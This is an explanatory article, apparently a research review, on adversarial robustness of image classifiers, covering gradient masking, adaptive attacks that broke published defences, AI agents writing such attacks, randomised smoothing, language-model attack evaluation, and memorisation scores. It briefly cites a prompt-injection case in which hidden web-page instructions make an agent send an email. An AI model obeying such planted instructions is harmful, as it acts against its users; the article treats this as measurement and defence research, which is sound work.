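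The area under the curve can be computed without choosing a budget, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter to the user. If an attacker must stay below 8 levels, the curve beyond 8 is irrelevant. Publishing the whole curve lets users read off the part they need.

### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. An ordinary network on the list has a test accuracy of 94.78%, close to that of the invented classifier, but a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Adversarial training had raised robust accuracy to 44.04% by 2018. The leading entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a test accuracy of 93.68%.

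A network called MeanSparse scores higher than that under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. However, an attack adapted to its extra component lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench lists the network second. The leaderboard accepts adapted attacks from outside researchers because new defences might otherwise be tuned to AutoAttack alone.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest network dated from 2024. The best ImageNet entry had a robust accuracy of 62.12% at the standard maximum-norm budget of 4/255. It is another version of MeanSparse, and its score comes from AutoAttack, so an adapted attack might lower it too. The leaderboard also misses some results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reported 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a billion-weight network trained on about a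 billion web images.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report test accuracy and robust accuracy, but not the test accuracy of a comparable network without the defence. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 robust networks. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower the robust networks' test accuracy was on average.

| Benchmark | Mean test accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to an ordinary network of similar design | Gap to the best ordinary network |
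|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Comparing similar designs gives a better estimate of how much the defence lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have a stronger design or more training data. The estimate is still rough, because the reference accuracies come from sources that used different training recipes. For 94 networks, Bunzel also found no published accuracy for the same design and used that of a related design. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and the other gaps by at most half a point.

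The average includes many old networks, and newer ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the maximum norm have an average test accuracy of 93.65%, about 6 points below the best ordinary network.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the owner of the invented classifier could replace it with Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 93.7% on ordinary images and rise from zero to 73.7% on attacked ones, if the attacks are as strong as AutoAttack. The replacement gives more correct answers overall once attackers alter more than about 1.7% of the images. For an average robust network, with 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.4% on attacked ones, the break-even point is about 12%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but letting through one forbidden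 picture may be much worse than blocking a harmless one. Adversarial training can also make a network leak more about its training data.

### Attacked images that people misread too

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains so far below 100%. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

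L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The full formula also includes the quality of the synthetic images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink to zero and the loss approaches E. With perfect synthetic images, that limit corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even approaching it with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available then.

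To investigate the limit, the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers classified the attacked images and then the originals, while GPT-4 classified only the attacked images. Assuming people would also classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. The attack had made some images look like a different class, including one of a horse that people did not recognise as a horse.

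The human error rate of about 10% only approximates the share of images that the attack spoiled, because people also misread some of the unaltered originals, which are small and blurry. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

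If these estimates are right, a network with human-like vision would score between 90% and 93% on this test, and a higher score would not mean better vision. But neither figure is a fixed ceiling. These images were designed to fool one network, and an attack on a different network would spoil different images. They were not designed to fool the human raters, and changes chosen for that purpose might lower the human score further. A network could also exceed 90% by using traces of the original image that people cannot see. The close match between the fitted limit and the human score is suggestive, but with three raters from the research team it could be a coincidence.

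### Whether small changes are a useful test

The main argument for testing small changes is that a network must resist them to resist stronger attackers. Someone who can upload any picture to a content filter can crop it, rotate it, add a sticker or adjust its pixels by a few levels. A network that fails against small pixel adjustments is vulnerable to that person, even if it resists the other changes. The argument covers only attackers who control the image file. Someone who sticks a label on a road sign can't set each pixel in the camera's image to within a few levels, so failing the small-change test is weaker evidence of vulnerability to that attack.

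Robustness to small changes is also convenient to measure. Such changes usually leave the correct label as it was, so a program can score millions of attacked images without anyone relabelling them. A precise limit on the size of the change lets different researchers run the same test and makes mathematical proofs possible. RobustBench lists further uses for robust networks, such as adapting them to new tasks and interpreting what they have learned. There is some evidence that the robustness carries over to other attacks. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against attacks limited by the maximum norm, yet it exceeded the best earlier results for networks trained that way by 14.2 points under the Euclidean norm and 12.9 under ℓ1.

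The first objection to the test is that the norms are poor measures of how similar two pictures look. Shifting a picture of thin stripes sideways by one pixel can change almost every brightness value by the full range, although people see the same stripes. Conversely, changes within 8 levels made some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images look like a different animal. The limit therefore excludes many harmless changes while allowing a few that change the correct answer. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within the limit, and a model with a high score under one norm can score 9.1% under another.

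Passing the test also does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each divided two of the classifiers, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Ten of the sixty participants judged each picture by choosing between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to divide it from another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85.0% of the time.

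The first result is less damning than it looks, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers to a question with two options. Exactly one of them therefore matched each person, and the average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%. The result shows only that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the rest.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide better evidence. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, since Reznik and colleagues chose these pictures because robust classifiers disagreed about them. They also cite earlier experiments with simpler images, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training thus seems to make a network's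 classifications more like people's, though differences remain.

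## Checking that an attack test does not overstate robustness

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, and it can be far too high if the attack is weak. Testing more images does not help, because the attack will miss the same kind of harmful change on those images too. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the network is hard to fool or just makes harmful changes hard for the attack to find.

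### Gradient masking

PGD and most other strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence causes *gradient masking* when it makes this gradient useless to an attack, even though altered images that fool the network still exist.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the slope of the loss is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 levels can push nearly every value across a rounding boundary, which changes the network's input by 16 levels. The defence therefore stops PGD from finding the harmful changes and may even make them worse.

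An attacker can overcome this by keeping the rounding when computing the network's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradients. The gradients are then slightly wrong, but they still point in a useful direction because a rounded image is close to the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the general form of this technique and also describes two other ways that defences mask gradients. A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, and a defence that runs the image through a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

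### How published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own.

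These are some of the results from both studies. The attacker could change each value by at most about 8 levels, or about 2.5 for the networks trained to disagree.

| Defence | Attacked in | Reported robust accuracy | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
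| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combining several networks through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Combining networks trained to disagree | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the image with other images, plus adversarial training | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
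| Dropping pixels at random and reconstructing them, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training may explain the robustness that remained in some defences. The network used in the image-mixing defence scored 42.5% without mixing, so the mixing had added almost nothing. Three of the combined defences did worse than adversarial training alone. For instance, the first of these in the table kept 30%, while an adversarially trained network without the coding kept 47%. The defence had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

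### Five checks on the attack

An attack that works properly meets certain conditions on any network. If one of these conditions fails, the evaluator should fix the attack before trusting its score. An attack can meet every condition and still be too weak.

A working attack must succeed once the budget is large enough, so the evaluator can begin by raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a budget of half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and a network that gives one fixed answer to that grey is right on only about 10% of a balanced ten-class test. Yet the reported accuracy of the error-correcting-code defence was nearly 40% at this budget, and its designers cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a step that the computer could not calculate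 accurately. Removing that step and changing the loss reduced robust accuracy at the normal budget from 57% to below 20%, and adding restarts and attacks aimed at each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

An attack should use enough steps and restarts that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. The original test of the networks trained to disagree used only 10 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and more steps did not lower it further. That 10% still overstated robustness. Three restarts per image lowered accuracy to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero.

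A plateau shows only that the search has got as far as its loss function can take it. One of the thirteen defences gave each class its own detector and predicted the class whose detector scored highest. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising all the scores together, which left the prediction unchanged. More steps would not have fixed this flaw in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

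The third check compares attackers with different access. Someone who has the weights can also run any black-box attack, so white-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones. By the same reasoning, a multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, and random guessing within the budget should not find failures that the gradient attack misses. If any of these comparisons fails, the gradient is probably misleading.

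The fourth check is a transferred attack, in which the evaluator makes altered images using a different network and tries them on the defended one. This should work less well than attacking the defended network directly. For the first defence in the table, transferred images lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack lowered it only to 80%. Their own paper reported both results, which were a sign that the direct attack was too weak. Passing this check means little, because even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

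Finally, the loss should rise along the attack's path. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD against the defence that keeps only the largest values, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. The loss was nearly flat around each image, with sudden jumps after changes of less than 0.1%. Averaging the slope over 20,000 random perturbations smoothed out the jumps, and the improved attack lowered robust accuracy to 0.16%.

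A smoothly rising loss does not say how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained to recognise clothing. Two of them had adversarial training, one with a budget of 0.1 (a tenth of the brightness range) and the other with 0.2:

| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
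| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |
| Average final loss at 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.440 |
| Agreement between successive gradients at the first step (1 = same direction) | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Durgule concludes from the similar losses that loss curves do not reveal robustness. But the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so one would expect similar curves. The result for gradient agreement is more convincing, because gradient agreement differed greatly between two networks with nearly the same robust accuracy at that budget. The number of steps before the network fails separated the networks best, but this measure partly overlaps with robust accuracy, since images that survive every step count as robust. None of the networks had a defence that masks gradients, so the experiment does not show how well any of these signals detects masking.

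Errors in the attack's code can also produce strange results. Against one defence, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and over 32% with another, although the difference is usually a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Cinà and colleagues report that public software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has compared with the original code.

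### Defences that answer at random

Some defences change the image or the network at random for each query. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, and the next draw may be different, so an attack should average the gradient over many draws at every step. The proposal for the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by sampling, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

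Randomness also gives the attacker a simpler option, which is to send the same picture again. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified *unaltered* test images 5% to 10% of the time. If each query has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in k queries is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that at least one query succeeds is 40% for 10 queries and 92% for 50. Someone who can upload a forbidden picture to a content filter 50 times would therefore probably get it through unaltered, so a threat model for a randomised defence has to specify how many queries the attacker gets.

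The measured robustness of a randomised defence also depends on the rule for counting successful attacks. Suppose an altered image fools the network on half of all queries. The attack has a 50% chance of success if the attacker gets one try, and is almost certain to succeed with 50. For some of their results, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten queries. This image would pass that test about once in a thousand attempts. The random resizing defence still had zero accuracy under this stricter rule, so its failure was not due to lucky random draws.

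### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. AI agents have since begun to write such attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) test them in *AutoAdvExBench*, where an agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce altered images that fool the defended network. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defences with public code, selected 211 papers, and got the code from 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences that two researchers had rewritten as clean, simple exercises for a self-study course.

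In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | Exercises | Original research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much stronger models have been released since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Attacks on some of the defences had been published and may have been in a model's training data, but giving agents the attack paper did not improve their success much. The large gap between the last two columns suggests that agents had more trouble with badly documented code than with the principle of an attack.

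An evaluator can use an agent as an additional attacker, but a failed attack by an agent is weak evidence of robustness because the 2025 agents failed on most of the research code.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no stronger attack can push accuracy below it. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, can certify large networks because it treats the network as a black box.

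It builds a new classifier from an existing network f. The new classifier adds random noise to the image many times, lets f classify each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each brightness value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof that a small change cannot alter the most common answer takes three steps:

1. Let p be the probability that f answers "frog" on a noisy copy of the image. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ, and the noisy copies before and after the move largely overlap.
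2. Nothing is known about f except p, so assume the worst. The probability of "frog" falls most if f says "frog" on exactly those copies that lie furthest back from the direction of the move. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. After a move of Euclidean length R, the probability is then still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
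3. "Frog" remains the most common answer as long as this probability is above one half, which means as long as R < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Suppose σ is 0.25, which is 64 brightness levels, and f answers "frog" on 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies. Allowing for sampling error, p is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No change of Euclidean length below 0.32 can turn the answer into anything but "frog", whatever attack anyone invents. (The guarantee covers the true most common answer, and there is a 0.1% chance that the sample overstated p.)

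This falls short of the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5, which would require f to recognise 97.7% of the noisy copies. Doubling the noise would lower the requirement to 84%, but f would have to classify much noisier images. Certifying the standard maximum-norm budget on CIFAR-10 is harder still, because that budget allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74. With σ at 0.25 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a Euclidean radius of only about 0.80.

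Certificates usually guarantee much less robustness than attacks suggest a network might have. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) call the gap between the two bounds significant, and add that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or need far more computation. In the example above, each answer takes 10,000 runs of the network instead of one. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because step 2 assumes a network far worse than any real one is likely to be.

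### Language models have no fixed budget

Both attacks and certificates depend on an exact definition of failure and a limit on what the attacker may change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models has neither and is not making progress. Whether a label is wrong is a matter of fact, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Researchers usually let the attacker write any input, and some also let the attacker retrain the model, so there is no limit to raise and no bounded set of changes for a proof to cover.

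Measurement is also less reliable for language models. Researchers commonly use another language model to decide whether an output is harmful, and many of these graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the grader can score almost perfectly while letting through every harmful output the grader misses. It is also hard to measure how much a defence worsens the model's normal performance, because no single test accuracy covers everything people use a language model for. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

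The first of the five checks also fails for language models. An unlimited attack on an image classifier must succeed, but Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often miss failures that people can find. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model resisted the other 40% or the attack missed prompts that would have worked.

Probably the best reply, which Rando and colleagues consider themselves, is that the image problem was well defined only because researchers had restricted it artificially. Researchers could restrict language attacks too, for example to a prefix of fixed length, but they chose to study realistic attackers instead, which makes their measurements messier. Some realistic attacks still have a clear criterion of success. If a web page contains hidden instructions for an agent to send an email, a program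 can check whether the agent sent it.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. The reply seems right that difficulty in measuring progress does not mean there has been none. The evidence from Rando and colleagues better supports the weaker claim that nobody can say how much progress there has been. The two sides also agree more on what to do than the title suggests. Rando and colleagues see value in demonstrating real vulnerabilities even when the harm is hard to quantify, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work. Schwinn and colleagues similarly propose measuring each kind of harm separately and using open models, which stay the same between tests.

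## Measuring memorisation of individual training examples

Suppose the invented classifier labels all 50,000 of its training images correctly, and 95% of its test images. The gap of five percentage points suggests that it has memorised something, but doesn't show which images. It might have memorised 2,500 images completely, and would mislabel each one if that image were left out of training. Or it might depend a little on every image, so that leaving any one out would lower the chance of labelling that image correctly by five percentage points. Checking which training images it labels correctly can't distinguish these cases, because it labels them all correctly.

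### The memorisation score

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman defined memorisation by comparing networks trained with an example to networks trained without it:

mem(i) = P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S) − P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i)

Here S is the training set, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the seed. For example, if 99% of networks trained with the image of the frog behind green glass, labelled "truck", predict "truck" for it, and 1% of networks trained without it do, its score is 0.98. An ordinary picture of a truck scores zero if 99% of networks classify it correctly whether or not they trained on it.

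The average score over the training set is training accuracy minus accuracy on left-out examples. Accuracy on left-out examples is close to test accuracy, so the five-point gap between training and test accuracy means the average score is about 0.05. The individual scores show how memorisation is distributed across the images.

### Why leaving out one example at a time is too expensive

A probability estimated from k training runs has a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√k, so reducing this to 0.1 can take 25 runs. Each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 needs its own 25 runs with that image left out, or 1.25 million runs in total. At the speed reported in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), training a 50-layer network on this dataset once takes about four hours on one graphics processor, so all the runs would take about 570 years on that processor.

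Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many examples at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on it from scratch.
3. Record which training examples the network labels correctly, including the 30% it never saw.
4. Repeat with new random subsets. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100.
5. For each example, take its accuracy among the networks that saw it and subtract its accuracy among those that did not.

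Every network now helps to score every example. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 saw any given image and 600 did not. Suppose 1,386 of the 1,400 label it correctly, and 240 of the 600. The score is 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59, with a standard error of

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,400 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 600) = 0.02

Almost all of this error comes from the 600 networks trained without the image. A larger subset would come closer to Feldman's original definition but leave fewer such networks, so 70% is a compromise.

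Feldman and Zhang also proved that the expected squared error is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where t is the number of networks and p is the smaller of the share included and the share left out, here 0.3. The last term covers the chance that the random draws leave too few networks of one kind, and is negligible here. The bound allows a typical error of 0.049 with 2,000 networks and 0.035 with 4,000. The size of the training set does not appear in it, so a million images need no more networks than 50,000.

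The method estimates the average score in a training set 30% smaller, which differs slightly from the original quantity. Networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for one trained on all of it. Left-out images are therefore somewhat harder for networks trained on the smaller sets, which makes the scores slightly too high on average.

### What Feldman and Zhang found

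About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Images with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones. This does not show that memorising them helps, because removing an image also removes whatever the network would have learned from it without memorising it.

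Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to measure the influence of each training image on each test image. Influence is the accuracy on the test image among networks trained on the training image, minus the accuracy among those trained without it. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

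Chance can explain few of these pairs. An influence of 0.15 is at least six standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once among ImageNet's roughly 64 million same-class pairs of a training and a test image.

CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in those pairs and retrained, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed, which is more informative because the 888 were chosen for their dependence on the removed images. Most of what the network gained from each of these training images was the ability to recognise one or two similar test images.

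### The long-tail explanation

Feldman's explanation of why training makes networks memorise mislabelled images of frogs starts from the observation that a class such as "truck" contains many kinds of picture, a few common and many rare. The rare kinds form the long tail of the distribution. Together they make up a large part of the data, and many have only one example in the training set.

Suppose a network trained without its only image of some rare kind would classify pictures of that kind correctly 40% of the time. If 90% of the labels on such single images are correct, a network that copies the label to similar pictures will be right 90% of the time. Copying improves accuracy whenever the label is more likely to be correct than the prediction the network would make without it. Nothing in training identifies which of the single images are the mislabelled 10%, so the network memorises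 those too. For a common kind of picture that the network already classifies correctly 99% of the time, copying one odd label would lower accuracy.

On this account, memorising useless labels is a side effect of getting the highest accuracy on data with many rare cases and few wrong labels. The single-source pairs fit this account well. The account also implies that anything that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to test examples that combine several rare features.

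### Objections and re-examinations

Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Feldman and Zhang report that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. These made up fewer than a fifth of the pairs, so the explanation does not depend on them, but they account for part of the effect on CIFAR-100.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that work in this tradition groups rare but valid examples with errors. A rare truck and a mislabelled frog can indeed both have a memorisation score of 0.98. Influence can sometimes separate the two kinds. A memorised training image that raises accuracy on a test image is probably valid, but one with no such effect may also be valid and have no similar image in the test set.

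Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that the score measures whether a network can generalise to an example from the rest of the data, not whether it has memorised the example. Even if a network has memorised two near-identical odd images, both would score zero, because removing one leaves the other in the training set. This objection holds for Feldman's definition but is weaker for the random-subset estimate. About 30% of the networks trained without one of the images were also trained without the other, so each image would score about 0.3.

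Becker and colleagues propose a different measure. They give every training image an extra random label and train one additional layer to predict it from the network's last internal representation, without letting this affect the rest of the network. On ImageNet, the layer learned about 70% of the random labels. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on individual images had almost no correlation (0.08) with their memorisation scores. The random labels test whether the representation is distinctive enough to tell one training image from another. A network can have such a representation without needing to train on a particular image to get its label right, so the memorisation score is still needed to measure how one example affected the network's answers.

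Becker and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for making the random labels predictable. If memorisation is useful mainly for rare cases, this should hurt most where data are scarce, and the results broadly agree:

- On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On small fractions of ImageNet it brought no gain.
- On a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately cut down, networks under the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images.
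- On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy. It did less damage on a version without duplicates between the training and test sets, so duplicates explain part of the loss.

Becker and colleagues improved accuracy on ImageNet while keeping the memorised images, whereas Feldman and Zhang lost 3.4 points by removing them, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Becker and colleagues' penalty acted only on the last layer, and some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers. When the penalty acted on all layers, test accuracy did not improve.

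In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues distinguish harmless memorisation, where a network learns the real pattern and memorises only the leftover noise, from harmful memorisation, where it memorises examples instead of learning the pattern. An example can have a high memorisation score in either case.

### The score describes a training procedure

The score compares training runs, so it describes a training procedure and a dataset, not a single trained network. Changing the procedure or the dataset can change the score.

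Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, using 400 training runs for each size. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. Small networks could not fit all their training images, so adding layers first raised accuracy on those images. Once that accuracy reached 100%, only accuracy on left-out images could still rise, which lowers the score. On ImageNet, the networks never reached 100% training accuracy, and the average score kept rising. Scores for individual images did not all follow the average. Most were lower in larger networks, but some, especially those of ambiguous and mislabelled images, were higher.

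In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, networks with different architectures but similar accuracy gave similar memorisation scores, so a model's owner does not need to recompute every score after a minor change to the network.

An example's memorisation score also depends on the other examples in the training set. If the set holds five pictures of a rare kind of truck, all five may score low, but if four are removed, the model will probably memorise the last one. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found a corresponding effect for privacy attacks. When they removed the examples most exposed to attack and retrained, examples that had been safe became exposed. Deleting the highest-scoring examples therefore does not reliably eliminate memorisation.

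### Cheaper substitutes

On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang's 2,000 runs took about 50 hours each on eight processors. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that need only one training run. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, suggest adding up an example's loss over the whole of training. Networks learn typical images early and unusual ones late, so an image that they end up memorising has a high loss for longer. They compared this and four other substitutes with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. These are the correlations:

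| Substitute | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss summed over training | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| How often the network forgets the example | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Curvature of the loss around the input | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

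The final loss does badly on CIFAR-100 because a network that fits nearly all its training images has a loss near zero on memorised and typical images alike. The summed loss does best overall and takes about 10,000 times less compute than the full estimate, but it ranks the most memorised examples poorly. This is partly unavoidable, since their scores are close together. Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise cosine similarity instead, which is 0.94 for the summed loss on the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images. That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because any two lists of positive numbers that vary little have a high cosine similarity. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues have since proposed a substitute that takes about ten times less compute than the summed loss.

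Results for the same substitute can also disagree. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) reports no correlation between memorisation and forgetting on CIFAR-100, whereas the table lists a correlation of 0.59 for a different network. Lukasik and colleagues found that the substitutes they tried did not capture how memorisation changes with network size. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out that each substitute has its own scale, so values from different substitutes cannot be compared.

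*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They use the slope and curvature of the loss at the final weights to predict how the weights would shift. Li and colleagues note that the approximation gets worse in deep networks, where the loss has many minima and its curvature is hard to estimate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first test of the long-tail theory on language tasks, measured memorisation with influence functions, so this problem weakens its evidence.

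*Retraining only the last layer* misses most memorised images. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so no image was fully left out of training. Test accuracy also pointed to this problem, since it was 75.8%, almost the same as with all the data, while full retraining on subsets gave 72.3%.

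The last layer can help to rank examples by privacy risk. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) combines an example's loss with a measure of how unusual its last-layer representation is. This score found the most exposed examples better than the loss alone did. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* instead ranks examples by how widely their loss varies during training. Of the examples it placed in the riskiest 1%, 92% belonged there.

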